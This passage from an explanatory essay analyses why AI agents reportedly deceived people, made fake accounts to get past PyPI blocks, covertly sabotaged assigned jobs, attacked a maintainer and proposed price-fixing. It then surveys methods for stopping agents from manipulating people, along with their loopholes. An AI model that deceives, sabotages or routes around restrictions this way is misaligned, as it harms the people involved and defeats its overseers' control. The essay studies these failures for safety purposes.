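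One explanation for this behaviour is that the agents were following instructions. AISI and Anthropic had asked their agents to carry out cyberattacks with safeguards switched off, and an agent might reasonably take deception to be part of the job. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation supports this explanation. But obedience can't explain why Gemini sabotaged a job it had orders to run, or why different models running the same vending business treated suppliers and customers so differently. A direct test would be to give one model the same task with and without a rule against deceiving outsiders. The authorisation experiment comes closest, but it involved attacking a company's systems rather than manipulating a person.

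Agents may also be imitating the human writing that language models learn from, which includes many blackmail plots, rebellious machines and online quarrels. The attack on Shambaugh fits this explanation quite well. Insulting the person who decided whether to accept the agent's code was unlikely to get it accepted, but a public accusation followed by an apology is common in arguments between people. The records in the Gemini scenario also contain a story the model could imitate, in which a boss ignores and silences an expert.

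Imitation seems a weaker explanation for what Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident, because each step responded to a particular obstacle. It needed an email address to register an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money for the phone number, failed, and then looked for a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Still, a model could have learned this kind of persistence from people's writing, so imitation and planning aren't mutually exclusive.

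The agents may also have behaved as they did because they suspected a test. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the job in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its stated suspicion made little visible difference, although the numbers are small.

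Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI examined this explanation by recreating the July incident in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they report that the model often decided that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend counting such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that nothing is real.

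Means-end reasoning is the most direct explanation for the July incident. AISI says the agent deceived people to complete its task, without being told to deceive them. The maintainer's approval was a step toward the flag, just as the person's position was a step toward the ice cream. On this explanation, the agent gave honesty and other people's interests too little weight to rule out the plan, and Mythos 5 seems to have done this more often than the other models in AISI's test. The agent need not have wanted power or disliked people. In the three incidents it examined in depth, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

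Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a warning from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that this kind of training encourages AI systems to get high scores instead of teaching them to genuinely help people. He gave the July incident as an example, saying the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle" and looked for lies and fake accounts that would get it past them.

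Williams and colleagues showed, using simulated therapy users, that training on ratings can produce manipulation. It is harder to show that this happened to Mythos 5. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but these didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training wasn't directly rewarding them. The company could not identify a single root cause. It has still renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that reward misconduct, so it evidently thinks Christiano's explanation may apply to other behaviour.

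*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's estimate that the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. The July incident gives some support to the first step in that forecast, since an agent deceived people who stood in its way. But the agent was pursuing a goal that AISI had given it, and a single maintainer stopped it by refusing to approve its code.

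## Whether an agent can be kept from using people as means

The maintainer in the July incident stopped an agent that was already trying to deceive them. Designers would prefer an agent that has no reason to try, or that holds back even when it has one. They can change how the agent scores its plans, penalize it for changing things, leave it unsure what people want, or train it to follow rules. Each method has to account for the fact that people's preferences change anyway, often for good reasons, and that the agent may find a permitted way to get the same result.

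### Ignoring what the agent gains through a person

In the ice-cream example, a penalty for pushing works only if the designer knows how large to make it. The path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues propose instead leaves out any reward that reaches the agent through a protected variable, such as the person's position. The designer chooses that variable, *Z*, and a default action, *ā*, such as doing nothing. The score of an action *a* is then

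$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right]$$

Here *U* is the total reward, and *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub> is the value the protected variable would have had under the default action. The calculation uses that value for the protected variable, while everything else responds to what the agent actually does.

If the agent did nothing, the person would stay on the path. So when the agent considers pushing them and taking the short path, it calculates the score as if they were still there, and the plan scores 0 instead of 10. The long path still scores 1, so the agent takes it. In the diagram of the decision, this is like deleting the arrow from the plan to the person's position. No chain of arrows then runs from the plan through the person's position to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on where the person is.

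The agent still responds to where the person is. If the person has already fallen into the river, their default course is to stay there, so the short path scores 10 and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that acted at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then chose the short path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

However, removing the agent's reason to push the person still leaves it with no reason to avoid doing so. Pushing the person and then going the long way scores 1, the same as leaving them alone, so the agent would be indifferent if pushing took no time or effort. It would also gain nothing by warning someone who was about to slip.

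The method requires an estimate of what would have happened to the protected variable without the agent's influence. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without that influence, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't reveal the path-specific effect beyond a single step. A designer can simulate the person's response to a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its present value. The estimate must not depend on what the agent does, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the variable.

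### Delicate but stable

Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for delicate parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Political beliefs are one example. Another is a share price, since a trading system that deliberately moved it might be breaking the law. A third is the mechanism that calculates an agent's reward, because an agent that altered it might escape any penalty for doing so.

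Ignoring a delicate variable is safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart easily when someone presses the right spots, but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions. Stability is hard to prove, although one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour can show that a variable is unstable.

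They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where copying the most accurate networks had made readers' interests change faster. In the simulation, loyalty determined how often each type of reader visited. They protected readers' interests but not their loyalty, because they thought it fair to win loyalty with good service. When choosing which networks to copy, they calculated each network's accuracy as if readers' interests had followed their default course.

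Over 100 runs, readers' interests ended closer to where they started than under ordinary selection. The three ways of estimating the default course gave similar results, though simulating a default policy worked slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving the networks between audiences, slowed the drift at first but eventually made it worse, because it also made the networks more accurate.

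Readers' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective. The simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations changed those interests faster because they showed the same kind of reader the same topic more often. The interests were delicate but not stable, so removing the incentive to change them could only slow the drift.

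### Freezing a person's preferences

A frozen preference model is a simple version of the same idea. The designer learns what a person wants now and rewards the system by that standard, whatever the person wants later, so the system gains nothing from making the person easier to please. Carey and colleagues, for example, propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a user's original opinions would predict. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this holds the protected variable at its present value.

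A system that serves a person's present preferences can still do harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with small models in which a person's preferences can change and the system can influence them. In one, a man called Bob believes in conspiracy theories and wants a recommender to keep showing him more. The system does so, and if Bob later loses interest by chance, it draws him back in, although by then he would rather it didn't. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Updating the system from time to time may not help, because someone who is locked in may sincerely ask for more of the same.

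Freezing can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He wouldn't pursue this on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant with a frozen model keeps encouraging him, because his life is going well by his original standard. The assistant gains from his writing and not from his change of heart, so the change is a side effect, but he is still miserable.

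A defender of path-specific objectives could let the preferences in the model develop as they would have without the system. This would avoid some lock-in, since people often change their minds unaided. But the poet would have kept his ambition even if nobody had encouraged him, so the assistant would still lead him into a life he hated. The system would also have no reason to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached without its help.

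### Charging the agent for changing things

An impact penalty discourages the agent from changing things whether or not the changes help it. The agent maximises

$$R - \lambda d$$

where *R* is its reward, *d* measures how much it has changed the world, and λ sets how much each unit of change costs. In the ice-cream example, it works like the earlier penalty for pushing. An agent with a path-specific objective may still change a protected variable as long as it doesn't gain by doing so, whereas this agent pays for the change either way.

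The penalty is therefore useful where stability fails. If the posts that most interest a user are also radicalising, a recommender with a path-specific objective will keep showing them. A recommender penalised for changing the user's beliefs has an incentive to show something else.

The designer has to decide what to measure the agent's effects against. If they are measured against the starting state, the agent is penalized even when the person in the ice-cream example simply walks away, so it may have a reason to keep them there. Measuring against what would have happened without the agent solves this, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. A system that has earned its reward for helping a smoker quit could reduce its penalty by getting them to start again.

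The weight λ is also hard to set. If it is too low, some manipulation is still worthwhile for the agent, and if it is too high, the agent does very little. Carroll and colleagues examined the extreme case of a system that must let a person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the best option for such a system was to do nothing.

### Leaving the agent unsure what people want

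All these methods add a restriction to an agent that already has a goal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes changing the goal. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from how people behave. Russell and his co-authors model this as an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's payoff without being told the person's preferences, which the person knows.

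Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others showed that such a robot can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it has a plan that is equally likely to benefit its owner by 10 or harm them by 8. Acting at once gives an average benefit of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. If the robot waits for the owner's decision, and the owner stops only bad plans, the benefit is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. The owner's freedom to refuse is therefore useful to the robot. By contrast, the coffee robot in Russell's earlier example had a fixed goal, so it could only lose by being switched off.

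This kind of deference depends on how much the robot thinks it can learn from the owner. If the owner makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is still worth 4.1. But if the robot has become 90% sure that its plan is good, it does better to act at once, which is worth 8.2, than to wait for the same owner, which is worth 8.02. The owner would now block good plans as often as bad ones, and blocking a good plan loses more than blocking a bad one saves. Russell also notes that uncertainty the robot can never resolve makes no difference, because the robot can average over the possible goals and pursue the result.

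According to Russell, a robot built this way will also generally leave alone any feature of the world whose value it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about a person's preferences, it will do things that give the person more options. But he lists as an open problem how to ensure that such machines have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He also leaves open how a machine should weigh different people's interests, which it would have to do before deciding whether to mislead an inspector for its owner's benefit.

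Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that systems built to do what people intend will tend to change those intentions, even if the systems never seek power, because people with fewer wishes and options are easier to satisfy. In their simulations, truthful systems that never coerced anyone could drastically change people's values, even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They propose scoring people's future ability to choose separately from their satisfaction, even at some economic cost. A system scored this way would need to forecast how each recommendation affects people's later choices, which would take a lot of computation if it had many users.

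### Rules that take priority over the task

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain means, however useful they would be. Microsoft published a draft code setting such limits for its own models on 14 September 2026. The code is meant to keep people in meaningful control, as Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying a model can override. Models may not assist cyberattacks, use deception or collusion to evade human oversight, or resist when authorised people correct them or shut them down. They must keep their reasoning visible and may not expand the goals operators give them. Any system they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct,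 Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

An agent that followed such a rule would exclude forging the safety inspector's report from its options, whatever it might gain. It would clear the fire exit and gain 4 loads, or accept failing the inspection if it couldn't clear the exit. If forgery only carried a penalty, a large enough gain could always make it worthwhile. The rule also fits the July incident closely. In the runs where the challenge looked impossible within its permitted scope, an agent that followed Microsoft's rule would have reported that it was stuck.

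There is no evidence yet of how well Microsoft's draft code of conduct works. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the company isn't yet training models on it. Microsoft plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

Other companies' models show why a written rule may not be enough. Claude Opus 5 kept proposing price-fixing schemes after recognising that they could be illegal. A model also has to interpret its situation honestly to see that a rule applies, and Mythos 5's interpretations were often dishonest.

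Developers can try to give a model a character instead of a list of forbidden acts, for example by training it to care about honesty for its own sake. This could protect people in cases that nobody thought to list. But an agent that gives honesty only some weight can still sacrifice it for other values, as Thorstad's reasoning about agents with several values implies. A developer could combine the two approaches by training a model to treat a few acts as forbidden and to use its judgement about the rest. The combination would still depend on training producing the character the developer wanted, and the therapy chatbots learned to treat most users well while exploiting a few.

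### When preferences would change anyway

Teachers, therapists and honest critics all change what people believe or want. An AI system that could never do this would be useless for much of what people want from it, so a practical method of preventing manipulation has to distinguish good influence from bad.

Carroll and colleagues show how hard this is with another version of Bob's case. Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories at first, and the recommender maximises how much he likes each video when he sees it. The first conspiracy video lowers its total by 100, because Bob hates it. But the video also converts him, so each later one adds 100. Over three videos, the recommender makes a net gain of 100. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change only once. If the person's average satisfaction after the change would be higher than the best the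 system could achieve without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

Converting Bob seems wrong. But suppose he hates exercise instead, and an app nags him until he loves it. As before, the app loses 100 for the first reminder and gains 100 for each later one. Many people would approve of the app, especially if Bob had installed it to get fit. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can make the same influence seem desirable, so the mathematics of Bob's preferences may not be enough to decide which influence is acceptable. We would also need to know how his preferences changed, such as whether he understood what the app was doing and could have stopped it.

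They compare eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should serve.

| Preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| Those the person starts with | It can lock the person in or make them miserable |
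| Those the person would have had without it | It can't help them improve on these, and may still do harm |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often it can only do nothing |
| Those at the present step only | It may use clickbait, and it is less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer must choose, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
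| Every set the person could come to have | Often it can only do nothing |

The last answer, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits influence only if the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as if the system had done nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to have. This rules out converting Bob, because the Bob who hates conspiracy theories would object, and the exercise app, because the Bob who hates exercise would object. If a system can't do anything that meets this condition, Carroll and colleagues suggest that its designers consider whether to build it at all. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem in theory.

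The same difficulty affects the other methods. Suppose a path-specific objective protects the safety inspector's beliefs. Forging the report gains the agent nothing, because its effect is calculated as if the inspector believed whatever they would have believed anyway. But clearing the fire exit also works by changing what the inspector believes, so it gains the agent nothing either. A tutor whose pupils' beliefs were protected would likewise get no credit for teaching them. An impact penalty on beliefs would penalize a sound argument as much as an effective lie if both changed the person's mind equally.

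A robot that is uncertain about people's preferences needs evidence from their behaviour, which it may already have influenced. Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy videos is evidence of what he now wants, but it doesn't show whether the recommender was right to make him want them. It helps that rules can refer to deception directly, but in Gibson's summary, Microsoft's rules on deception cover malicious deepfakes and attempts to evade oversight. Neither clearly applies to a sales assistant that tells customers only the truths that favour a purchase.

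### Permitted routes to the same result

An agent can obey a restriction exactly and still get what the designer meant to rule out. The agent whose objective protects the inspector's beliefs gains nothing by changing this inspector's mind. But its objective doesn't protect the choice of inspector, so if it can have the building reassigned to a more careless one, it can use that choice as a means to gain the 10 loads.

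In the news service, similarly, a network could still become more accurate by changing which readers came back. The mix of readers changed about as fast as before, so the networks didn't visibly do this more to make up for the method they had lost. A more capable system that planned ahead might have done so.

Rules have the same weakness. The booking chatbot got round its filter by talking users out of booking. Microsoft's rule on delegation closes one important loophole, since an agent that won't deceive anyone itself could otherwise have another system do it. Its rule that a model must fail rather than work around the code is broader, because it covers workarounds that nobody has listed. But the model has to recognise them as workarounds, and the chatbot could have described its advice not to travel as sensible.

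Gaps in a restriction become more dangerous as an agent considers more plans, even if the agent isn't trying to evade anything. Suppose a restriction rules out 99% of manipulative plans, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that considers 10 such plans has about a 10% chance of finding one that the restriction allows, while an agent that considers 300 has about a 95% chance. The agent will use that plan if it scores higher than the honest alternatives.

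Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that a machine that really aimed to satisfy human preferences wouldn't look for loopholes, since exploiting one would leave people worse off by their own standards. This is an advantage over a list of prohibitions. But the reply doesn't cover a machine that changes people's preferences, because the machine may then satisfy the new ones.

Designers who prefer path-specific objectives can protect more variables as they discover new routes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to protect is a difficult ethical choice, and that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. Protecting each additional variable can also make the agent less useful. If the warehouse's designers also protected the choice of inspector, the agent would no longer gain from having the inspection reassigned to someone careless, but it would also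 gain nothing from reporting an inspector who demanded bribes.
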